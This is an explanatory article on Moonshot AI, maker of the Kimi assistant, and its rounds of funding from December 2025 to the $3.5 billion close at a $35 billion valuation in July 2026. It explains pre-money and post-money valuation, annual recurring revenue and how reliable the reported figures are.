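# Moonshot AI's June 2026 funding round at a $30 billion valuation

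## Moonshot AI and how a private company is valued

In June 2026 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the AI assistant Kimi, sought to raise between $1 billion and $2 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion, as Jiang reported in *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies* (2026). Six months earlier its valuation had been $4.3 billion, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). When the round closed in late July, Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion and its valuation was $35 billion, which ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) gives in Singapore dollars in its title. Moonshot was already seeking more money at a $50 billion valuation, ahead of a planned listing in Hong Kong.

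### The company and what it sells

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in early 2023 with people he knew from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Born in 1992, he had studied computer science there in the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Zhipu (Z.AI in English), now a rival. According to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026), Yang then completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years and interned at the AI laboratories of Meta and Google. His two best-known papers, on the language models Transformer-XL and XLNet, date from 2019. Transformer-XL carried information over from one stretch of text to the next, and Moonshot later made long texts its first focus.

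Before Moonshot, Yang and his partners raised nearly $100 million for a start-up called Recurrent AI. Yang and one of those partners, Zhang Yutao, left it after ChatGPT appeared, and Zhang became Moonshot's chief technology officer. Recurrent AI received a stake in Moonshot, but five of Recurrent AI's investors still took the two men to arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that they had begun raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the necessary waivers. Caixin Global reported that negotiations over equity were still going on in September 2026, so Moonshot's ownership remained partly unsettled as its valuation rose.

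Yang holds about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity, according to corporate filings cited by Caixin Global. His share of the whole group may be different because Moonshot has had a red-chip structure, in which an overseas holding company owns or controls the business in mainland China. The company's backers include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the venture capital firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, as Gordon notes in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026).

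Moonshot released its Kimi chatbot in October 2023, and it accepted up to 200,000 Chinese characters at a time. According to *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, Yang believed that a model able to process a user's entire history at once could adapt to that person without further training. By early 2024 the limit was 2 million characters, and that November Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users. In early 2025, advances by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, shifted investors' attention from user numbers back to model quality. Moonshot cut its advertising, dropped a model called K1 and put its resources into a more ambitious one, K2.

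K2 followed in July 2025 as an open-weight model. Others could download its weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, and run it on their own machines under a licence. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, released both the base version, which had only learnt to continue a text, and the post-trained version, which had been trained further to act as an assistant. The licence had few requirements. Its one added condition, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, was that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2".

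Moonshot hoped to attract attention by giving away a model that was expensive to make, according to Chen in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, which also describes a wider belief among developers that open release speeds adoption. The drawback is that other firms can host the same model and sell access to it, while the developer bears the cost of the research. The other firms' only significant costs are "GPUs and energy", Ameya Karnitkar of the measurement firm Larridin told Gordon, GPUs being the chips that run the model. Moonshot nevertheless kept to open weights with Kimi K3, the much larger model it launched in July 2026 while the funding round was still open.

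Moonshot mostly sells the convenience of using models that it runs itself. Kimi's *Pricing details* lists international subscriptions at $19 to $199 a month. Each plan includes monthly credits, and subscribers who use them up can buy more. Subscriptions also cover agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. Kimi Code writes software, Kimi Work handles office tasks on the user's computer, and Kimi Claw, which comes with the more expensive plans, runs around the clock on a cloud machine.

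Developers mostly use the API, which lets their own software send requests to a hosted model. They pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (Kimi, 2026) lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input that the system has processed before.

### Pre-money, post-money and the price of a share

Anyone can look up a listed company's share price, but a private company's shares have a price only when somebody buys them. This usually happens in a funding round, when the company issues new shares for cash. The company and its investors first agree on the pre-money valuation, which is what the business is worth without that cash. Adding the new cash gives the post-money valuation.

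Suppose a hypothetical company has 10 million shares, and its founder owns half. Investors agree to a pre-money valuation of $100 million, so each share costs $10. They invest $25 million and receive 2.5 million new shares, which makes the post-money valuation $125 million and gives them 20% of the company. The founder still has her 5 million shares, but her stake has fallen from 50% to 40%, a reduction called dilution.

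A year later, a second group of investors agrees to a pre-money valuation of $250 million. The company has 12.5 million shares, so the price is $20 per share. The new investors put in $50 million for 2.5 million new shares, the post-money valuation comes to $300 million, and the founder's stake falls to a third.

The first investors paid $10 a share for stock that now costs $20, so their holding has doubled in value. The step-up, which is a round's pre-money valuation divided by the previous round's post-money valuation, is also two ($250 million over $125 million). Comparing the two pre-money valuations gives a multiple of 2.5, and comparing the latest post-money valuation with the first pre-money valuation gives a multiple of three. All of these calculations are correct. They differ because a valuation is the share price times the number of shares, and every round adds shares. If the second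 round had raised the same $50 million at $10 a share, the post-money valuation would have risen from $125 million to $175 million with no change in the share price.

Even the step-up only approximates the rise in the share price, because companies also issue shares to employees between rounds. If this one had issued 1.25 million such shares, the same $250 million would have come to about $18.20 a share. The newest shares also usually carry rights that older ones lack, such as being paid first if the company is sold at a low price, but the headline valuation counts every share at the newest price.

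Coverage of Moonshot in June 2026 is similarly loose. $30 billion is almost exactly seven times $4.3 billion. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, reports a sevenfold jump, while TechNode reports a surge of nearly sixfold and Jiang an increase of more than sixfold. All three describe the same pair of numbers, since a value seven times as high as before is six times higher. None of these figures is the gain on a share bought in December, because Moonshot sold new shares in the meantime, including a $2 billion round in May. The June price was a step-up of roughly 1.5 times from that round's post-money valuation of about $20 billion.

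### Annual recurring revenue

Investors judge whether a company's price is high by comparing it with sales. The revenue multiple is the company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. Revenue from the past twelve months understates the current sales of a fast-growing business, so young companies prefer to quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is the current rate of repeating sales scaled up to a year, for instance one month's sales times twelve. Suppose the invented company had repeating sales of $1 million last month but only $5 million of revenue over the past year. At a valuation of $300 million, its multiple is 25 on ARR and 60 on actual revenue, so a reader who does not know which one an article means can be badly misled.

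Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) describes ARR as "a gauge of future sales". It is a good gauge if this month's customers stay. A customer who subscribes to Kimi's $199-a-month plan immediately adds $2,388 to ARR, but Moonshot receives only $199 if they cancel after a month. Longer contracts can also end early, and ARR on the day of signing doesn't account for that.

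API sales are even harder to convert to an annual figure, because developers pay for what they use. If a customer runs its entire archive through a model once, in June, multiplying that month's bill by twelve counts revenue for work the customer never ordered. The seller largely decides whether to treat such a burst as recurring, since ARR is a management figure outside the audited accounts. This matters a good deal for Moonshot because more than 70% of its revenue came from the API by June 2026, according to *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost).

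ARR also leaves out costs. Every reply from Kimi uses time on expensive chips, and Moonshot has to pay to train a model before it can sell any replies. Outsiders can't tell from the $300 million of ARR that the company reported to investors in June whether it was making or losing money.

### How the figures get out

Moonshot publishes no accounts, so nearly everything known about its funding comes from people with access to the deals, most of them anonymous. One person familiar with the matter told Jiang about the launch of the June round. The people who told the press about its close asked not to be named because the information was private, and Moonshot did not answer an e-mail about it. The number of sources can vary from claim to claim within a single article. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* cites three people for the filing, two for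 a valuation of $50 billion, and one for the plan to raise $3 billion in the listing.

Valuations can also become public through advisers. HF Capital, the financial adviser on the June round, gave the target valuation in a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and later removed the details. The deletion is no reason to think the figure is wrong. An adviser knows the terms first-hand, but it also has an interest in making the round look sought after.

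Some news about Moonshot comes from documents it sends to its shareholders. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) drew on an e-mail telling them that the company would dismantle its red-chip structure, and Bloomberg learnt of a resolution for shareholders to approve a listing. Such documents are fairly good evidence of what a company intends, because its owners have to act on them. Figures that a company uses to pitch investors are weaker evidence. Moonshot gave its June ARR to investors during the funding talks, people at institutions close to the company passed it to a Chinese financial newspaper, and 钛媒体 repeated the newspaper's figure. This kind of repetition is common, so many articles with the same number may share a single source.

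Sometimes the accounts disagree. On 22 July Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, had a source who put the closing round at $30 billion; on the same day Dina, in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (2026), put it at $31.5 billion. Arithmetic favours the second figure, at least as the pre-money valuation, because $31.5 billion plus the $3.5 billion raised makes the $35 billion reported a week later. DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026) does label the $35 billion as post-money, but a notice on the item states that an AI model wrote it, so the sum is better support than the label. (Caixin Global's digest of its profile of Yang carries a similar notice.)

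Company denials also need close reading. On 3 August, *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (香港商報 [Hong Kong Commercial Daily], 2026) reported Moonshot's denial that it would apply for a listing that month. In early September, TechNode relayed a report that Moonshot had just applied, and the company had no comment. The earlier denial covered only August, so it may well have been accurate.

The most reliable facts about Moonshot are those that outsiders can check, such as its price list, licences and corporate register entries. The size of a finished round is the next most reliable, if several people confirm it and the amounts add up. Targets for a round still under way deserve less weight, since Moonshot first sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion. A named source is better than an unnamed one but may not be neutral. Wang Xinyu, the source of the spring ARR figures that TechNode reported,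 is a partner at Meituan Longzhu, the investment arm of one of Moonshot's backers.

Estimates by outside research firms need the most care. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* puts annualised revenue at $1 billion in August 2026 and labels this an estimate, but it also dates the $4.3 billion round to January 2025, almost a year too early. Audited accounts in a listing prospectus would be more reliable than any of these sources, but Moonshot filed confidentially in September.

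## The earlier rounds, from about $4 billion to $20 billion

Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025 to just over $20 billion in early May 2026. The company sold shares at at least three different prices in that period. Before that, the last round Sacra lists was for $300 million in mid-2024. The jump to $10 billion in February probably had more to do with the stock-market debuts of two rivals than with Moonshot's own sales. By May, its sales had grown enough to help explain the higher valuation.

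### December 2025: $500 million at $4.3 billion

Yang Zhilin told his staff in a letter dated 31 December that Moonshot had completed the first of these raises, a $500 million Series C round. The venture capital firm IDG Capital led with $150 million, and existing shareholders Alibaba and Tencent bought more shares, according to *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. TechNode (2025) also names Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, among the existing backers who took part.

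Most of the coverage doesn't specify whether the $4.3 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money, but Pandaily's *Kimi Raises $500M in Series C, Cash Reserves Exceed RMB 10 Billion* calls it post-money. On that basis, the pre-money valuation was $3.8 billion, and the new shares made up nearly 12% of the company, including about 3.5% bought by IDG.

In November, Moonshot had released K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons step by step and can use tools such as a web browser. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several benchmarks. Yang wrote that the number of paying users had grown by 170% a month between September and November and that overseas API revenue had quadrupled. The South China Morning Post partly credits K2 Thinking for the API sales, though a model released in November can only have helped at the end of that period. The growth in users is hard to interpret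 because press reports of the letter give the rate but no totals. Two months at 170% would multiply the number of paying users by about seven, but that number may have been small to begin with.

In the letter, Yang said he planned to use the money to buy GPUs "more aggressively" and speed up the training of K3, 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍*, an article for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Some of the money would go to staff incentives in 2026 and to buying back employees' share options, which lets staff turn options into cash before a company goes public.

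Moonshot now held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash, and Yang told staff that he was in no hurry to list. He argued that Moonshot could still raise more from private investors than from the stock market, and that its last two rounds had each raised more than most IPOs do. The comparison was reasonable at the time, since MiniMax, one of the two rivals then preparing to list in Hong Kong, hoped to raise $538 million, only slightly more than Moonshot had just raised privately. Investors had also offered Moonshot considerably more than it accepted, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026).

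### January and February 2026: the rivals list, and the price doubles

Zhipu and MiniMax both began trading in Hong Kong in January, and their shares rose sharply. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot AI to close on another massive funding round* (2026) reports that CNBC, citing two unnamed sources, said on 19 January that Moonshot was about to close another round at a $4.8 billion valuation. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi's valuation jumped by $500 million in a month* (2026) attributes the increase in valuation directly to the listings, which led investors to reassess Moonshot's value.

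The January listings gave investors their first stock-market price for a Chinese company whose main business was large language models, and so a better benchmark for valuing Moonshot. They also showed that such a company could list, which gives private shareholders a way to sell. Cheng's *Moonshot AI sparks investor frenzy as Z.ai and MiniMax reset valuation benchmarks*, which the news site KrASIA adapted from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that institutions that invest in venture funds had been urging the funds' managers to get into Moonshot since the second half of 2025. It adds that some firms that had stayed out of large models now wanted to buy, and that European investors were interested too.

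The $4.8 billion valuation may not have meant a higher share price than in December. SiliconANGLE doesn't report the size of the raise or whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was post-money and Moonshot was raising around $500 million, the new investors were paying the same price per share as in December.

A much larger increase followed within weeks. Bloomberg's *China AI startup Moonshot targets US$10 bil valuation* reported that Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital had committed more than $700 million by 17 February, as the first instalment of a larger raise. Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot was targeting a $10 billion valuation but might not reach it. On the same day, CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026), citing the Chinese newspaper China Star Market, reported that the $700 million had already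 taken the valuation past $10 billion and that another round at $10 billion to $12 billion was under way.

The two accounts differ on whether the first $700 million was invested at the $10 billion valuation. A later Bloomberg article from March, *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation*, suggests that it was, citing people familiar with the matter. The reports don't specify whether the $10 billion includes the new cash, but including or excluding the $700 million changes the valuation by only about 7%.

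Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y all owned Moonshot shares before February, so the higher price also raised the value of what they already held. Prices that existing owners agree with the company are weaker evidence of its value than prices that newcomers pay. But newcomers also wanted to buy. Sources told KrASIA's Cheng that institutions that had missed the previous round were driving the next tranche, and one likely buyer was Cathay Capital, whose managing partner had said as recently as May 2025 that the firm had not invested in general-purpose models. 李 also lists the venture firm Gaorong and the medical device maker Jiuan as backers, citing Tianyancha, a service that compiles Chinese company records.

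Moonshot also released a new model, K2.5, in January. By mid-February, developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to many companies' models, were using it far more than models from DeepSeek or Google. The testing site Artificial Analysis ranked it second among open models, behind Zhipu's newest. But Bloomberg judged that Moonshot trailed both Zhipu and MiniMax in commercialisation, and its $10 billion valuation was only about a third of either company's market value.

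Moonshot did not urgently need the money. Yin Qi, chairman of the rival developer StepFun, put the cost of staying competitive in base models at 3 billion to 5 billion yuan a year, so Moonshot's cash in December would have covered at least two years at that rate. Yang had the larger goal of overtaking Anthropic, and the stated uses of February's money were the same as December's: computing power, K3 and staff incentives. But Bloomberg's sources said the talks had begun in late January to satisfy demand from investors. That supports the view that the rivals' listings, more than Moonshot's own needs, determined the timing and the price.

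### March 2026: $18 billion sought

By 14 March Moonshot was in talks to raise up to another $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. An open-source agent called OpenClaw had become a craze in China, and Moonshot was among the first companies to offer its own hosted version, Kimi Claw, which ran on K2.5. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the launch Moonshot sold more in a month than in all of 2025. If that is right, sales in 2025 were very low for a company worth $4.3 billion at the end of that year. Investors seemed undeterred by Anthropic's accusation in February that Moonshot had trained its models on the outputs of Anthropic's model Claude, a practice known as distillation.

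There is no sign that Moonshot closed a separate round at $18 billion. In its May account of the company's fundraising, Bloomberg wrote only that Moonshot had sought the extra $1 billion. The March talks most likely grew into the May round, which raised $2 billion at a post-money valuation of about $20 billion. That makes the pre-money valuation about $18 billion, the same figure as in March. If the March figure was also pre-money, Moonshot doubled the size of the planned round without changing the share price.

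### May 2026: $2 billion at $20 billion

On 6 May the Chinese technology outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot was about to complete a $2 billion round. According to CnTechPost's summary of the report, *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026), Meituan's venture arm, called Long-Z or Dragonball in English, led with more than $200 million. The other investors included China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, and CPE, a private equity firm formerly called CITIC Private Equity. Yicai Global (2026) also lists Tsing Ventures. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) gives the $20 billion valuation as post-money. Song, in *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion*, calls the round Moonshot's largest since its founding.

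The May round is better sourced than the earlier ones. Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round* reports that HF Capital, which had advised some of the investors, stated the amount and valuation publicly, and that Meituan's venture arm confirmed to Bloomberg that it had taken part.

Sales had grown since February, with ARR passing $100 million in early March and $200 million in April. According to LatePost, some business customers had offered guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access to Moonshot's computing capacity, which suggests that the company had enough customers but too few chips to serve them.

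Moonshot had also released K2.6 in April. It was better at writing software and could coordinate up to 300 sub-agents on parts of a task. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) reports that it has about 1 trillion parameters, or weights, and is divided into 384 "experts", small networks that specialise in different kinds of work. K2 Thinking was about the same size, so the improvement since November had not come from a larger model, which Moonshot was saving for K3.

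In its account of the May round, LatePost reported that competitors were trying to hire Moonshot's core staff, who had done well in coding models, and that the company planned to keep them by substantially increasing share options in 2026. The account includes no spending plan like the one in Yang's December letter.

By May, the headline valuation was about 4.7 times December's, but a share bought in December was worth at most about 3.9 times its original price. The step-up was about 2.2 or 2.3 times from December to February, depending on whether February's $10 billion includes the new cash, and between 1.7 and 1.8 times from February to May.

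HF Capital announced the round on 7 May, but the deal took several more weeks to finish. Yicai Global (2026) still described it as "nearing completion" on 19 May. On 8 June Bloomberg's sources said it was about to close, while Jiang, citing HF Capital, wrote the same day that Moonshot had completed it in May. On 30 June *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reported that the round had closed only recently, using the word 交割, which refers to the point when money and shares change hands. Investors normally sign an agreement before then, so HF Capital may well have been counting from the signing. Moonshot was therefore asking new investors for June's higher price before it had finished selling shares at the old one.

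### Why Meituan, Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile might buy

Venture firms such as IDG and 5Y buy shares to sell them later at a profit. Meituan, Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile also want a profit, but they run businesses that Moonshot's models could help or harm. Strategic investors like these may pay more for shares than a purely financial investor would.

China Mobile has the clearest case for investing. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that China Mobile could eventually build Kimi's agents into its telephone services, reaching hundreds of millions of people, and that Moonshot could get steadier access to computing from China Mobile's large cloud business (Cheng, 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*). Wang is an outside observer and was describing a possibility, not a contract between the two companies.

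Wang also thought that state investors wanted technological self-sufficiency as well as financial returns. Several joined in May, including China Mobile, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group. If he is right, the $20 billion valuation partly reflects national policy, in addition to expected profits.

Alibaba and Tencent are in an odder position because they compete with Kimi. Both put more money into Moonshot around the Lunar New Year holiday in February, while spending heavily on cash gifts and other promotions for their own AI apps. A stake gives them some protection if Moonshot's models turn out better than theirs. Both also sell cloud computing. Moonshot planned to spend much of its money on computing, and anything it pays a shareholder for computing becomes that shareholder's revenue. Alibaba and Tencent also wanted to avoid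 dilution.

Meituan's reasons are less clear. It earns money when people order meals and other goods through its app, and the winter promotions for AI apps had included free drinks. If customers get used to ordering through an assistant, the assistant's owner can influence which delivery company gets the order. Meituan would then have good reason to want good relations with an independent developer. It cannot have bought much control, though, because $200 million at a $20 billion valuation is a stake of about 1%.

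The strategic investors probably did not push the price far above what others would have paid. Meituan supplied only about a tenth of the money raised in May, and CPE, a financial investor, also invested in that round.

### Counting the rounds

Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) called the June raise Moonshot's third financing in six months. The other two are probably the February raise at $10 billion and the May round at $20 billion. The December round also falls within the six months before 8 June, and counting it would make June the fourth. Bloomberg may have left December out or treated December and February as one round, since in February it described the new money as an expansion of an existing round, and in March it called December's $500 million a tranche.

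The round letters support counting February, May and June separately from December. December's round was Series C, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) calls the raise after June's the G round. That leaves D, E and F for February, May and June, assuming Moonshot did not skip a letter or use one for a smaller sale.

By LatePost's different count, which TechNode (2026) reports in English, Moonshot completed three rounds worth $1.9 billion in January and February, and raised $3.9 billion in under six months including May's money. Only $700 million of the $1.9 billion matches a raise whose size other outlets reported. The other $1.2 billion could have come from the January deal at a $4.8 billion valuation and the sale at $10 billion to $12 billion that had begun by 17 February. Or LatePost may have included December's $500 million, which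 would leave $700 million to explain. Moonshot's total from December to May is therefore about $3.9 billion if LatePost included December's money, and about $4.4 billion if it didn't. Cheng at China Daily dates the $3.9 billion from the beginning of 2026, which points to the higher total, but that article may be repeating LatePost.

| When reported | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
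| 31 December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion post-money | IDG Capital (lead), Alibaba, Tencent, Wang Huiwen |
| 19 January 2026 | Not reported | $4.8 billion, basis unclear | Not reported |
| 17 February 2026 | Over $700 million | $10 billion, basis unclear | Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital |
| 14 March 2026 (talks) | Up to $1 billion sought | $18 billion, probably pre-money | Probably became the May round |
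| 6–7 May 2026, closed by late June | About $2 billion | Just over $20 billion post-money | Meituan's venture arm (lead), China Mobile, CPE, Tsing Ventures |

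## The June 2026 round, from launch to close

Moonshot was still collecting money from its May round when Bloomberg reported on 8 June 2026 that the company was talking to investors about another. It wanted to raise more than $1 billion, and as much as $2 billion, at a valuation of $30 billion. The round closed seven weeks later, having raised $3.5 billion. The pre-money valuation had risen by only 5%, to $31.5 billion, so Moonshot met the extra demand mainly by selling more shares.

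### Early talks at $30 billion

Bloomberg's sources also said the terms might still change, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian translation of the story, *Китайський штучний інтелект Moonshot шукає 30 мільярдів доларів*. At $30 billion, Moonshot would be worth more than MiniMax, which had a market value of about $20 billion that day, but less than Zhipu, which was worth about $80 billion.

The first accounts differ on what the $30 billion covered. TechNode called it a pre-money valuation. Jiang's source said the round could value Moonshot at "as much as" that sum, which could also mean a ceiling on the post-money valuation. If the $30 billion included $2 billion of new money, the pre-money valuation was $28 billion, 1.4 times May's valuation instead of 1.5. HF Capital, the adviser that later removed the details from its WeChat post, put the target roughly 50% above May's $20 billion, which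 is consistent with either reading.

The pre-money reading is more likely. Three weeks later, two Chinese newspapers gave a slightly higher figure, and both labelled it pre-money. Somebody would probably have remarked on a 12.5% rise from $28 billion to $31.5 billion. Jiang's "as much as" may only mean that no investor had agreed to the price yet.

### How the price rose to $31.5 billion

The higher figure appeared on 30 June in 李's report for National Business Daily and, according to 钛媒体's *ARR破3亿美元，月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*, in Shanghai Securities News. The two reports have such similar wording that they may well share a source. According to both, the new round had started just after May's round closed, so the formal offer to investors may date from late June rather than from the talks that Bloomberg reported.

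A price can move like this because the first figure in a funding round is only a proposal. The company and its adviser ask investors how much they might buy and at what valuation. One or more lead investors then negotiate the main terms, usually in a short document called a term sheet, most of which is not legally binding. Other investors join on the same terms. The price becomes firm when the investors sign agreements to buy the shares, and they pay at the closing. Until the signing, the company can ask for a higher price if it finds more buyers than it expected, and a disappointed investor can leave.

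Moonshot's sales had also improved by then, with ARR passing $300 million in mid-June, about a week after Bloomberg's story. A 5% increase in the price looks conservative compared with that growth.

The newspapers' source might instead have given $31.5 billion as a planned post-money valuation, which the newspapers mislabelled. In that case, the share price had not changed, and the figure was $30 billion plus $1.5 billion, the midpoint of the range Moonshot was seeking. The final numbers make this less likely, because adding $3.5 billion to an unchanged $30 billion would have produced a post-money valuation of $33.5 billion, while Bloomberg and the Chinese newspapers all reported $35 billion.

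Jiang's source still gave the old figure on 22 July. This person correctly expected the round to close in late July or early August, so they evidently knew the schedule and may have rounded the price or remembered it from June. The difference matters little, since for $3.5 billion investors would have received 10.4% of the company at the lower price and 10% at the higher one.

### The close at $3.5 billion

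News of the close came on 29 July. Bloomberg reported it, citing people familiar with the matter, in a story that ChinaTechNews.com reposted as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. The Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily also reported the close in a story marked as an exclusive, which 东方财富网 carried that afternoon as *月之暗面Kimi完成F轮超35亿美元融资* (2026). The newspaper called the round Series F and put the amount at slightly over $3.5 billion. It also reported that Moonshot had closed the round early because it had exceeded its target "more than three times", and that it had brought forward the next round, originally planned for August.

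TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly closes $3.5 billion round at $35 billion valuation* (2026) instead describes the amount as roughly twice the upper end of the target. The two descriptions are compatible if STAR Market Daily's source was counting from the lower end, because $3.5 billion is 3.5 times $1 billion and 1.75 times $2 billion. The Chinese phrase may also refer to the money investors offered, including any that Moonshot turned away. A round is oversubscribed when offers exceed the company's target. The company can then accept more money, cut back each investor's share or raise the price. Moonshot clearly accepted more, but it is unknown how much it refused.

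It is less clear whether Moonshot confirmed any of this. *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资* (东方财富网, 2026), a copy of a story by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, says the reporter confirmed the close with the company. About an hour later, 华尔街见闻 ran the same story under the same title, but in that version the reporter had only "learnt" of the close. *月之暗面Kimi完成35亿美元F轮融资 Pre IPO轮已提前开启* (李, 2026) and *K3发布后，月之暗面Kimi将完成新轮融资* (吕, 2026) both reported that evening that Moonshot had not responded, and it did not answer Bloomberg either. The confirmation was therefore probably an error or a remark the company did not want on the record.

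Tencent Finance also cited a source close to Kimi, quoted in 华尔街见闻's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, who said the figures matched "what we've heard". That sounds like hearsay. Bloomberg's several sources are stronger evidence for a $3.5 billion raise at a $35 billion valuation, as is the consistency of those figures with the pre-money figure from a month earlier.

Tencent Finance also called the May round Series D, though Series E fits better with the letter F for this one.

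### Who invested

Neither Bloomberg nor the Chinese newspapers named any investors when the round closed. The next day, KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* named one, China's National AI Industry Investment Fund, which was reportedly among the lead investors. The news site adapted the article from the Chinese outlet IPO Zaozhidao.

The central government set up this fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025) reports that the industry and finance ministries guide it and that part of its money comes from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund. Moonshot was an unusual choice for a fund meant for early-stage projects because, although only three years old, the company was valued at $31.5 billion. The similarly named Beijing AI Industry Investment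 Fund, which Cheng lists among the new state-backed shareholders in May, is a separate investor.

Lead investors normally negotiate the price that everyone else pays, so if the national fund was one of them, government policy may have influenced the price, as it may also have done in May. But the claim about the fund is second-hand. KrASIA also mentions lead investors in the plural, so at least one other investor probably accepted the same terms, perhaps for purely commercial reasons.

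KrASIA names about a dozen other Moonshot shareholders, including the investment firms Capital Today and YF Capital and the games company 37 Interactive Entertainment. The list does not show which of them bought shares in June or July.

Foreign investors could probably take part as well. Moonshot was dismantling its red-chip structure, which might have made it harder to accept dollars from abroad. But according to Сизов's translation, Bloomberg had reported that the company planned a joint venture that would still let foreign backers invest. KrASIA adds that Moonshot may have aimed to complete the restructuring in July, so some investors may have been negotiating for shares in a group whose legal form was about to change.

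### What the new money bought

| | Launch terms, $1 billion raised | Launch terms, $2 billion raised | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $30 billion | $30 billion | $31.5 billion |
| New money | $1 billion | $2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $31 billion | $32 billion | $35 billion |
| New investors' stake | 3.2% | 6.25% | 10% |
| Step-up from May | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.575 |

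The step-ups take May's post-money valuation as exactly $20 billion. It was just over that, so the true figures are slightly lower.

Suppose an investor paid $200 million in May for 1% of Moonshot, roughly what Meituan's venture arm did. After the July close, the investor would own 0.9% of a company valued at $35 billion. That stake would be worth $315 million, a gain of 57.5%, the same as the step-up. This calculation ignores any shares Moonshot issued to employees in between.

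Existing owners gave up more of the company than the launch terms implied. At a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion, raising $2 billion would have meant selling 6% of the company, and raising the additional $1.5 billion meant selling another 4%. To raise $3.5 billion by selling only the 6.25% implied at the launch, Moonshot would have needed a pre-money valuation of $52.5 billion, close to the $50 billion it was already seeking in its next round by the time this one closed.

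Despite strong demand for the shares, Moonshot may have had little freedom to raise the price by July. Investors who had settled on $31.5 billion in June would have resented a late increase, and a state fund might have needed to seek a new approval. Moonshot also had an immediate use for the cash. On 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Taking the money at the agreed price and seeking a higher one in the next round avoided a delay and gave this round's investors an early paper gain.

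### Sixfold, sevenfold and the price of one share

Headlines about the $30 billion valuation differed between "sixfold" and "sevenfold", probably because Chinese and English express increases differently. National Business Daily reported in a headline on 8 June that the valuation had risen "6倍" in half a year. With a verb of increase, this phrase normally counts only the amount added, so a rise of 6倍 takes a value to seven times its starting level. TechNode, citing the same newspaper, reported a surge of "nearly sixfold", which fits the exact increase of 5.98 times December's valuation. Bloomberg divided the new valuation by December's and got seven.

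The Chinese count is misleading in English because most readers would take a sixfold increase to mean that the valuation rose to six times its old level, which would be only $25.8 billion. "Sevenfold" describes the headline valuations better.

Larger multiples followed in July. The post-money valuation of $35 billion is 8.1 times December's. Tencent Finance reported that the valuation had risen twelvefold in six months, but that is roughly true only of the $50 billion valuation Moonshot was still seeking, which is 11.6 times December's. No investor was yet known to have invested at that valuation.

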